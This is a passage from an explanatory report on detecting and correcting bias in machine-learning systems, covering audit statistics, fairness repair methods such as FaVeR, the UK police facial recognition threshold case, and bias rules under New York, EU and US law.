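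Restoring the old network also restores the 0.20 gap, so the employer should decide before release whether to fall back on the old network or on human reviewers. Even if the repair holds, twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level will produce at least one false alarm in about 46% of years. The manager should therefore confirm an alarm on new data before acting on it.

### Why the audit data can't choose the repair

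Suppose the true gap is 0.08, the limit is 0.05, and gaps measured on the audit data have a standard error of 0.03. The engineers try 20 repairs, each of which changes some individual decisions but leaves the true gap at 0.08. They measure all 20 on the audit data and keep the one with the smallest measured gap.

If the 20 measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, the luckiest one will be far below zero. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the integral for the expected extreme of a sample. For 20 draws it is

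$$20\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{19}\,\varphi(x)\,dx \approx 1.867$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The smallest measured gap is therefore expected to be about

$$0.08 - 1.867 \times 0.03 \approx 0.024$$

which is less than half the limit. Each useless repair has a 16% chance of measuring below 0.05, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does is $1 - 0.84^{20}$, or about 97%.

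In practice the errors are not independent, because the engineers test all 20 repairs on the same people. If the sample happens to contain unusually strong applicants from group B, every candidate's gap looks smaller. This shared error doesn't help any candidate beat the others. If every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, only the unshared part of each error affects the choice, and the expected smallest gap is

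$$0.08 - 1.867 \times 0.03 \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

| Correlation between errors | Expected smallest gap | Chance that a useless repair passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.024 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 65% |
| 0.9 | 0.062 | 34% |
| 1 | 0.080 | 16% |

There is evidence that similarity between models protects real test sets from the effects of overuse. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 image classifiers on the ImageNet benchmark. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants repeatedly tested their models on one dataset and a second, unused dataset decided the winner. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

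These results are only mildly reassuring for fairness repairs. The ImageNet test set has 50,000 images, so a typical classifier's accuracy has a standard error of about 0.002, and picking the best of 20 models with independent errors would be expected to overstate accuracy by less than 0.004. A gap estimated from a few hundred people can easily have a standard error 15 times that of ImageNet accuracy. Engineers also tend to design each repair after seeing how the last one did. For $k$ models chosen in advance and $n$ test cases, Mania and colleagues give the possible error as roughly $\sqrt{\log k / n}$, but it can reach about $\sqrt{k/n}$ when choices depend on earlier results. With 20 models, and ignoring constants, that is 2.6 times as large.

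In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) show that a favorable test can mislead. They used the Fairlearn toolkit to train four kinds of model to select women and men at equal rates, and repeated this on ten random splits of mortgage data from Boston. Logistic regression had an average gap in selection rates of 20.1 percentage points, about twice as large as any other model's. But on its best split, its gap was 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A lender that reported only that split could present the worst model as the fairest. The researchers retrained the models for each split, so some of the variation comes from training. They recommend that developers document every analysis and register their fairness tests in advance.

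Reusing audit data can also exaggerate a repair's benefit by overstating the original gap. If 20 groups all have a true gap of 0.08 and an auditor picks the one with the largest measured gap, that measured gap will be about 0.136 on average. When the auditor tests new people from the same group, the measured gap will fall to about 0.08 on average, even without any repair. This is one reason to re-audit the original network along with the repaired one.

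### The remedy and what it costs

The remedy is to use three separate sets of people to find the gap, to build and choose the repair, and to test the repair. With true positive rates around 0.8, estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.03 takes about 356 qualified people from each group, so three sets take almost 1,070 from each. Because only 30% of group B's applicants are qualified, the employer would need about 3,600 applicants from B with known outcomes.

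Even then, a useless repair would have a 16% chance of producing a measured gap below 0.05. A stricter rule is to pass a repair only if the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval for the gap is below 0.05. With a standard error of 0.03, the measured gap would have to be almost exactly zero to pass, and a perfect repair would pass only about half the time. With four times as many people in the re-audit (about 1,400 qualified applicants from each group), a perfect repair would pass 95% of the time and a useless one less than once in 5,000.

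Unlimited attempts are unsafe even with fresh data. A team that tested 20 useless repairs on 20 different samples would have 20 independent chances of error, which is the worst case in the table above. The team should agree on a maximum number of re-audits in advance, or make the rule stricter for each new attempt.

### When to stop looking for a better repair

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that trains the same kind of model many times with different random seeds. The company keeps only models that are accurate enough for its business and looks for the one with the smallest gap in selection rates. The next model could always have a smaller gap, so the company needs a reason to stop searching.

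After $t$ models, let $u$ be the smallest gap so far. The next model can't improve on it by more than $u$, and the researchers prove a limit on the probability that it improves at all. Multiplying the two gives a bound on the expected gain:

$$u \times \left[1 - \left(\frac{t-1}{\delta} + 1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}\right]$$

Here $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the bound fails at some point in the search. The company stops when the bound falls below the cost of training one model divided by the value it places on removing one unit of the gap. Suppose the smallest gap stays at 0.05, $\delta$ is 0.05, and another model is worth training only for an expected gain of at least 0.005. The company can then stop after 70 models.

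The bound is conservative because it covers the case where the next improvement removes the whole gap. In experiments on credit, employment and mortgage data, the actual expected gain fell to hundredths of a percentage point per model after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than 10 models.

A company could show the result to a court or an internal compliance team as evidence of a reasonable search. But the guarantee covers only the value of searching further with the same random procedure. The chosen model's gap will still tend to look smaller than it is, so the company needs a re-audit. The rule also doesn't apply when engineers redesign the repair after each result.

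### FaVeR: an automatic loop

Some tools automate a small part of the pipeline. *Fairify*, a tool for proving that a network treats similar people alike, produces a counterexample when the proof fails, and *Fairify* (2022) suggests using these counterexamples for repair. FaVeR, which Fayyazi, Xiao and colleagues, in *Efficient Counterexample-Guided Fairness Verification and Repair of Neural Networks*, presented at the IJCAI conference in 2025, does this in a loop:

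1. A verifier searches for two people who differ in a protected attribute, are almost identical otherwise, and get different decisions. One solver proposes which neurons are switched on or off, and another checks whether any real-valued inputs would produce that pattern.
2. If no such pair exists, FaVeR certifies the network and stops.
3. Otherwise, it gives each neuron $i$ a sensitivity score, the difference between its activations for the two people:

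$$S_i = |\sigma_i(x) - \sigma_i(x')|$$

4. It selects the neurons that score at least halfway between the lowest and highest scores. Starting from the last layer, it changes each one's incoming weights $W$ by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\lambda S_i |W|$$

   where $\eta$ and $\lambda$ control the size of the step. It reverses any change that costs too much accuracy.
5. It runs the verifier again on the changed network.

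Fayyazi and colleagues prove that small changes of this kind bring the two people's outputs closer. The proof assumes that lowering any of the selected weights has this effect, but the score doesn't show whether it does. Like BiasScore in Fairness Pruning, it has no sign, so it can't distinguish a neuron that widens the difference from one that offsets it. This could make the repair slow or unsuccessful, but it can't produce a false certificate, because the verifier checks the final network.

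The verifier also avoids the best-of-20 problem. It covers every possible input instead of a sample, so FaVeR can run it any number of times without the result becoming too optimistic. The accuracy checks use a sample, so they still need fresh data.

The researchers tested FaVeR on 26 networks, three of which were already fair:

| Dataset and protected attribute | Networks | Neurons in each | Total time | Largest loss of accuracy |
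|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, age | 5 | 35–318 | 8–50 seconds | 2.2 points |
| German credit, sex | 5 | 23–138 | 0.2–140 seconds | 2.0 points |
| Adult, race | 12 | 10–221 | 6–41 seconds | 2.3 points |
| COMPAS, race | 4 | 24–900 | 0.6–2 seconds | 1.4 points |

All the networks passed the final verification. FaVeR's verifier was about 20 times as fast as Fairify on average and reached a verdict on seven networks where Fairify couldn't. Larger networks didn't always take longer, since the network with 900 neurons took 2 seconds and one with 114 took 140. A competing method, REGLO, left the bank networks with an average accuracy of 28%, compared with 87% for FaVeR. Fayyazi and colleagues point out that REGLO's objective doesn't include accuracy.

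Some of FaVeR's repairs may have worked by giving everyone the same answer. The four German credit networks it repaired differed in size and original accuracy, but all ended at exactly 69.33% accuracy, the same as the fifth network, which needed no repair. As with ProF on the same data, this is about what approving everyone would give, and the researchers don't report approval rates.

FaVeR's guarantee is broader than ProF's, but it too covers only individual fairness. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (2021) describes an earlier loop for group fairness, which builds a simplified probabilistic model of the network, uses it to find the most influential neurons, and adjusts their weights if verification fails. FaVeR is far from handling a pretrained language model, which has billions of weights and no input column for race that a verifier could change. Neither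 loop can check whether the criterion is appropriate or the labels are right.

### What developers do with fairness toolkits

Free software for both auditing and repair has existed for years, so many developers could run most of this pipeline today. In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) examined how developers use such software and found 204 public GitHub projects that used at least one of 13 fairness toolkits, such as AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn. Six of the toolkits can only detect bias.

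About 71% of the projects were tutorials or experiments. Of the 60 that addressed a real problem, 83% used what the study calls utility metrics, such as counts of false positives, and only 17% directly used a group fairness metric. None used metrics for subgroups or individuals. The 83% is hard to interpret because the category includes both raw counts, which a developer can use to compare groups, and helper functions unrelated to fairness. The paper's percentages suggest that about 22 of the 60 projects used a repair method, so most apparently stopped at measurement.

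One project, about the use of force by London's Metropolitan Police, shows what can go wrong. In the code that the study reproduces, the developer measures a classifier's errors by ethnicity, reweights the training data so that ethnicity and outcome are no longer related, and then measures the reweighted data. Reweighting removes the disparity from that data by design, so a good result doesn't show whether a classifier trained on it is any fairer. The same code scores the ratio between two groups' selection rates by its distance from 0.5, although equal treatment gives a ratio of 1, so a model that selected one group half as often as the other would get a perfect score.

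Das and colleagues also analyzed 4,212 posts from the toolkits' discussion pages. About 20% asked for opinions, such as which approach to take, and the researchers conclude that users generally don't know how to validate the results of a repair. Developers thus seem to struggle most with steps 3 and 6, where they have to make the decisions themselves. The study covers only public code, and companies may be more or less careful in their private systems.

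### One organization or two

A company that audits and repairs its own model has large advantages. It knows how it collected the data, can inspect the weights and can test an explanation the same day someone suggests it. An outside auditor with only black-box access would struggle with step 2 and couldn't carry out most of the repairs in step 4. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that the law should require companies to look for less discriminatory models while they build their own.

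But a company that evaluates its own repair also has many ways to make it look successful. Besides reporting only the most flattering metrics, it can add or remove sensitive attributes until the model looks fair, a practice that *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) found, in a case study on predicting public health coverage from US census data, that evaluating the same model differently can greatly change its fairness score. None of this requires dishonesty, since an engineer who has spent a month on a repair can easily find a good reason to exclude the one small group with poor results.

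It is better for the company to do steps 2 to 5 and for an outside auditor to control step 6, because separating the roles completely would be slow, and an auditor who designs the repair also loses independence. Before the repair begins, the auditor writes down the groups, metrics, exclusions and passing rule, and keeps the re-audit data secret. If the repair fails, the auditor tells the company only which condition it didn't meet, because detailed results would help the engineers fit the next attempt to the people in the re-audit data.

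Keeping the final test from the engineers slows the company down somewhat, since they can't check each idea against it. The test also requires data the engineers haven't seen, on people whose outcomes are known. For hiring, the employer itself may supply the data, in which case the auditor should choose the sample and make it inaccessible to the engineers before they start work. A separate team inside the company could do the auditor's job more cheaply, but it would be less independent if it reported to the manager who wants to release the model.

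## Who must detect bias and who must correct it

The pipeline in the previous section belongs to a company that wants to close the gap. In other cases, the person who measures a gap often can't change the system, and the people who can may not want to. Laws on AI bias address some of this problem, but they usually describe the duty to measure bias in more detail than the duty to correct it.

### A correction that lasted a month

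When British police have a picture of an unknown suspect, for example from a security camera or a doorbell, they can search for the same face among about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The search software, made by Cognitec, gives each photograph a similarity score and returns those above a threshold. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test.

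Several bodies share responsibility for this system. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, buys the software. A chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on behalf of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), as the minister Sarah Jones said in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). Officers in each force decide which results to follow up.

The Home Office commissioned the test from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how researchers combined photographs of 401 volunteers with about 180,000 real custody photographs. They ran 3,914 searches for volunteers whose own photographs were not in the collection, so any result was a false match. At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rates were:

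| Person in the picture | Searches that returned a false match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |
| All men | 1.5% |
| All women | 3.8% |
| Aged 21 to 29 | 5.2% |
| Aged 42 to 76 | 0.1% |

An audit by race alone would have missed that nearly all the false matches for Black people came from searches for women. The people at risk from these errors are strangers in the database who happen to look like the person pictured.

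The differences are clearly real, but their size is uncertain. Even if all 3,914 searches had been for white people, 0.04% would be fewer than two false matches, so any ratio that uses the white rate is very imprecise. The rate for Black women is based on about ten pictures of each of 60 women, and a few women with close look-alikes could account for much of it. The real database is about 100 times as large as the test collection, so it has many more potential look-alikes.

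At a threshold of 0.9, the software returned no false matches, so the gap in false positives was gone. But it found only 91.9% of the volunteers who were in the collection, compared with more than 99% without a threshold. The share it found also differed by group. It found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers.

Draft results reached the Home Office in March 2024, and ministers learned of the bias that October, according to another of Jones's answers in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). Police chiefs had learned of it in September. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the NPCC then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and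 the NPCC reversed the order the following month. Its lead for the database, quoted by DESIblitz, defended the reversal as the best way to protect the public from people who could cause harm.

With the higher threshold, three quarters of the searches that had produced a lead no longer did. The number of leads is a poor measure of what the police lost, because a false match also counts as a lead. In the laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.9 lost only about 8% of the correct matches. If the police used a similar threshold, then either most of the lost leads were false, or pictures from real cases score so much lower than the test photographs that many correct matches were lost too. The police could have found out which by checking a random sample of the lost results to see how many showed the right person.

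The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in use. The Home Office says the police setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. The laboratory measured a rate of 91.9% at a threshold of 0.9, so the police setting is probably well below that.

The public learned of the bias in December 2025, about 20 months after the draft results. The deputy head of the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the ICO had heard about it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

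### Human checks as a substitute for correction

The Home Office argues in its defense that software never decides anything. A trained operator reviews every possible match, and then an investigating officer does the same. Both must treat a match as intelligence, not evidence, and look for other evidence before acting. After the test, the police reissued their training and guidance.

Such checks can prevent many mistakes without removing the disparity. Suppose officers wrongly accept one false match in ten, whatever the person's group. Searches for absent Black women would then point to the wrong person in 0.99% of cases, and searches for absent Black men in 0.04%. Mistakes would be much rarer, but still about 25 times as common for Black women as for Black men. To close the gap, officers would have to be much better at spotting false matches for the groups that the software handles worst.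 The laboratory left human review out of its test, so the results don't show whether officers do this.

The Home Office also asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces, to look into the searches, and its report came out in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relies on the Guardian's coverage, inspectors found that some investigators didn't know a match was only intelligence. Some had not looked for enough other evidence, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found that officers had searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several faces, and that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

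These findings weaken the Home Office's position considerably. The safeguard had existed throughout, and the police had reissued the guidance, but some of the people supposed to apply it didn't know the rule. But a small number of cases is not evidence that the checks usually fail. By November 2025, as Wilding and Boffey note, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match.

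*Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, cites the inspectors' count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026. The software returned at least one possible match in 74% of them, compared with 56% before the threshold changed. The two figures may count different things, and neither measures how many matches were correct.

### The replacement software

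The Home Office's permanent remedy is to buy different software, made by Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that, on the same photographs, the software found everyone who was in the collection and returned no false matches at any threshold between 3052 and 3981 on Idemia's scale, so there was no gap between groups.

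Outside that range, gaps appeared between groups. At a threshold of 7727, the software found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women. At a threshold of 2010, it returned false matches for 8.2% of people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% of those over 41. The result therefore depends on the police choosing a suitable threshold and keeping it, which is what went wrong before.

A test with no false matches also leaves some room for error. Black women account for roughly 600 of the searches, and zero false matches in 600 independent searches is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.5%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the searches cover only 60 women and the photographs are clearer than most security footage. The laboratory warns that image quality may require a different threshold. In its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the Home Office promises to monitor accuracy and fairness in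 use.

The replacement software is late, and the police are still waiting for it more than two years after the NPCC first tried to correct the bias. In December 2025, the Home Office expected it to become operational in 2026. In March 2026, Jones said that police would test it in the coming months. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on November 4, says that forces will be able to roll it out from 2027.

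Updating the old software might have been quicker. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police use version 5.5, although Cognitec has reached version 5.9. Cognitec says its upgrades have significantly reduced bias. The Home Office would have needed an independent test to confirm this, but it already had the photographs and a laboratory able to run the test.

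The government now plans to require independent bias testing of any such technology that law enforcement uses. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) also proposes an oversight body with powers to enforce standards. In extreme cases, this body could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The enforcement power matters more here than the testing duty, because the police already had an independent test in 2024 but no outside body had made them act on it.

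### When companies did correct the gap

Publicity led to a much faster correction after an audit of commercial software. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that predict a person's gender from a photograph. They used PPB, the face dataset on which Kim and colleagues later tested their repair. The products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on any other group, and the researchers named the companies when they published the results.

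Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, two companies that the first audit had not included:

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit → second | Error for everyone, first audit → second |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% → 1.5% | 6.2% → 0.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% → 4.1% | 9.9% → 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% → 17.0% | 12.1% → 4.4% |
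| Amazon | not tested → 31.4% | not tested → 8.7% |
| Kairos | not tested → 22.5% | not tested → 6.6% |

All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions within seven months and reduced their gaps. Amazon and Kairos, which were added in the second audit, had error rates for darker-skinned women about as high as those in the first audit. This suggests that being named made a difference, but Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so those companies may have been improving too. The second audit also reused the first audit's photographs, and by then the companies knew about the benchmark. A new set of faces would have been a better test of whether the improvement was general.

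The companies had an easier choice than the police. Their corrections reduced errors for everyone, so they could sell a better product and end the bad publicity. The police could only adjust a threshold, and they counted every lost match as a drawback. Their audit was also secret for more than a year, so nobody outside could object when they reversed the correction.

### New York City: a duty to publish

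New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers tools that use machine learning or similar methods to score, classify or recommend people for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

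The auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest rate among the groups. If the tool produces scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The groups are sexes, racial and ethnic categories, and combinations of the two. The audit does not cover age or disability. The published summary must give the source of the data, the number of people in each group, the rates and the ratios.

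In the running example, the auditor would report a ratio of 0.56. The employer could publish that number and keep using the network unchanged, because the law sets no minimum ratio. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has confirmed in its guidance that the law requires no specific action after a bad result. The required ratio also can't show the 0.20 gap in true positive rates, because it is calculated without data on who was qualified.

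Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a rejected applicant could use a published ratio of 0.56 as evidence. This might push an employer to correct the tool, or not to publish. The rules make it easy not to publish, because they cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or can overrule them, and the employer judges whether it does.

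Few employers appear to have published anything. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an outsider can't see whether an employer uses a tool the law covers. The missing reports may also be the worst ones, in which case the published ratios would understate the bias.

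*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (Office of the New York State Comptroller, 2025) found that New York City's enforcement of the law was ineffective. The city department responsible for enforcement relied mostly on complaints and received only two in the law's first two years. When the comptroller's auditors tested the city's helpline, three quarters of their calls about hiring tools didn't reach the right place. The department had found one case of noncompliance among 32 companies, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

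Waiting for complaints works poorly for this kind of bias because a rejected applicant from group B sees only their own rejection and can't compare the groups' selection rates among 2,000 people. The law was supposed to give applicants that information, but they need it before they can know there is something to complain about.

### The European Union: a duty to mitigate

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to correct bias as well as detect it. A provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and high-risk systems include those used for hiring and for assessing creditworthiness. Under Article 10, the provider must examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. It must then take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and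 mitigate" them.

Article 10 doesn't specify a fairness metric or an acceptable gap. A provider who equalized selection rates and one who equalized true positive rates could both argue they had taken appropriate measures, even though each would fail the other's test. This flexibility makes sense for a law that covers many kinds of system, because the right criterion differs between hiring and cancer screening. But it leaves the hardest choice, which criterion to use, to the provider until regulators, courts or technical standards narrow the options.

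The article is also mainly about data. A gap can come from a shared threshold or from the way an employer uses the scores, and a provider could improve its data without changing either. Other parts of the act address some of these problems. Under Article 20, for instance, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must fix, disable, withdraw or recall it.

Repairing a system can change who is responsible for it. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an employer who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Moving a threshold that the vendor designed to be adjustable probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification. Fine-tuning the weights to close a gap between groups might count, if the original assessment didn't foresee the change and it affects whether the system complies with the Act. An employer who discovers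 a gap may therefore find it safer to send the problem back to the vendor than to fix it.

These duties do not apply yet, because the amendments that introduced Article 4a also postponed the high-risk rules, until December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

### Article 4a: permission to use sensitive data

Article 4a, in force since July 2026, deals with an obstacle to both detecting and correcting bias. Auditing for ethnic bias requires data on people's ethnicity, which EU data protection law normally forbids companies from processing, along with data on religion, health, sexual orientation and some other characteristics. The ban doesn't cover sex or age, so companies could already audit for those under the ordinary rules. The original act made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to organizations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other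 AI systems and models.

The exception applies only where the processing is strictly necessary for "bias detection and correction", and it comes with these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job effectively.
- The organization limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms in place of names.
- Only authorized people have access, and the organization documents that access.
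- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The first condition should be fairly easy to meet for a gap between groups. Synthetic applicants can show how a name affects a network's decisions, but measuring how often the network rejects qualified applicants requires data from real applications.

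Two of the other conditions fit badly with a careful repair. The deletion rule suits a correction that happens once, but a repaired network needs a re-audit and then regular monitoring. An organization could reasonably argue that it hasn't corrected a bias until the re-audit confirms the correction, and keep the data until then. For later monitoring, it would need to collect new data and justify that separately. The ban on access by other parties, read literally, also makes it hard for an independent auditor to hold the re-audit data. The auditor might have to write the test and let the organization run it, which would lose some of the protection an outside auditor provides.

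Article 4a allows organizations to collect this data but doesn't require them to. A company outside the high-risk categories can still avoid learning about its gaps by not measuring them.

### United States: measuring is safer than correcting

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits two kinds of employment discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of their race, sex or another protected attribute. *Disparate impact* means using a practice that looks neutral but harms one group more, unless the employer can show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, the employer can lose if it refuses an equally effective alternative that does less harm. An employer that finds a gap between groups may worry about disparate impact if it does nothing and about disparate treatment if it uses race to close the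 gap.

The Supreme Court faced this conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave its firefighters written and oral exams for promotion. On the exam for lieutenant, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. The pass rate for Black candidates was 0.54 times the rate for white candidates, close to the 0.56 in the running example. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. Firefighters who had done well, nearly all of them white, sued.

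The firefighters won by five votes to four. The majority held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment. An employer can justify such a step only with "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A large gap in pass rates isn't enough, because the employer might still be able to defend the exam as job-related. The four dissenters would have required only good cause to believe the exam would not survive a challenge. They also argued that the firefighters had no right to promotions the city had not yet made.

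*Ricci* doesn't restrict audits. The majority accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that all groups have a fair opportunity. But the ruling makes the cause of a gap legally important. An employer who knows only that its ratio is 0.56 is in New Haven's position. It has much better evidence for making a change if it can also show that the network is less accurate for group B's applicants and that another model works just as well with a smaller gap.

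### Does *Ricci* apply to repairing a model?

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) took *Ricci* as a reason to build fairness into a system from the start, because correcting the system after an audit might be unlawful. *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (Kim, 2017) replied that the law allows employers to audit their algorithms and correct the bias they find. Kim distinguishes such corrections from *Ricci*, where the city took away firefighters' results after they had studied for months for an exam with known rules. A company that changes its model for future applicants takes no results away from anyone, and those applicants have no right to be judged by the old model, especially if it was inaccurate.

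The opposing argument is that future applicants can lose out because of race too. If a company uses racial data to choose the new weights, someone who would have got an interview under the old model may not get one now, because the company changed the model to alter the racial results. Title VII protects individuals, so a better result for the group doesn't answer that person's complaint. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions gave this argument more support, although it concerned different laws.

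Kim has the stronger case when a repair makes predictions more accurate for the disadvantaged group. Raising group B's true positive rate to 0.8 with no increase in false positives corrects mistaken rejections of qualified people. Selecting 45% of group B regardless of qualifications is much closer to what the *Ricci* majority objected to. Leveling down is hard to defend on either view, because it takes interviews from qualified people in group A without helping group B.

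US law restricts group-specific thresholds more directly. In 1991, Congress prohibited employers from adjusting scores or using "different cutoff scores" on employment-related tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. If scoring resumes with a network counts as such a test, lowering group B's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 appears to be illegal, whatever the reason. An employer could argue that ranking resumes is not a test in the ordinary sense, but relying on that argument would be a considerable risk.

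The legal risk therefore varies with how a repair uses group membership. The following ranking is a reasonable reading of Title VII, not settled law:

| Correction | When it uses group membership | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds for each group | At every decision | High |
| Discarding or reversing decisions already made | After the results are known | High without strong evidence of liability |
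| Fine-tuning the weights with group labels | Only during the repair | Disputed |
| Choosing the model with the smallest gap from several equally accurate ones | Only when comparing models | Lower, but disputed |
| Correcting wrong labels or adding relevant features | Only to find the problem | Low |

Separate thresholds for each group are the most exposed to a legal challenge, but in Cruz and Hardt's experiments on large tabular datasets they matched or beat every other method with much less computation. A US employer may therefore have good reason to choose a repair that doesn't require an applicant's race at the time of the decision, even if it takes more computation or works slightly less well.

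### Federal policy and Colorado's retreat

Since 2025, the federal government has also stopped pressing employers to correct gaps of this kind. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order making it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible and directing agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then moved to close its pending disparate impact cases by the end of September. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organizations that receive federal money.

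An executive order can't repeal Title VII, so applicants can still bring disparate impact claims themselves. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a court in California let applicants over 40 pursue a collective claim, under a separate age discrimination law, that a hiring software company's tools had disadvantaged them. But private plaintiffs rarely have the data to show a gap, which federal agencies used to be able to demand. Employers now face less legal risk if they leave a gap alone, and at least as much risk of a disparate treatment claim as before if they close it.

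Colorado tried to make correcting bias a duty under state law. Its 2024 AI act would have required both developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A company that discovered such discrimination would have had to report it to the state's attorney general within 90 days. Under the act, using a system to test for bias and mitigate it would not itself have counted as algorithmic discrimination. This would have given companies some protection under state law, but not under Title VII.

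The act never took effect. Legislators first delayed it from February to June 2026. In December 2025, another executive order, against state AI laws, singled it out on the grounds that it might force models to give false results to avoid differences between groups. That objection holds only if the uncorrected results are true, which is doubtful when a gap comes from wrong labels or from a network that judges one group less accurately. In May 2026, Colorado replaced the act with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027 and relies on notices, explanations of unfavorable decisions and human review. A rejected applicant will be able to ask a person to review the decision, but a reviewer who sees one application at a time can't detect a difference between two groups' selection rates.
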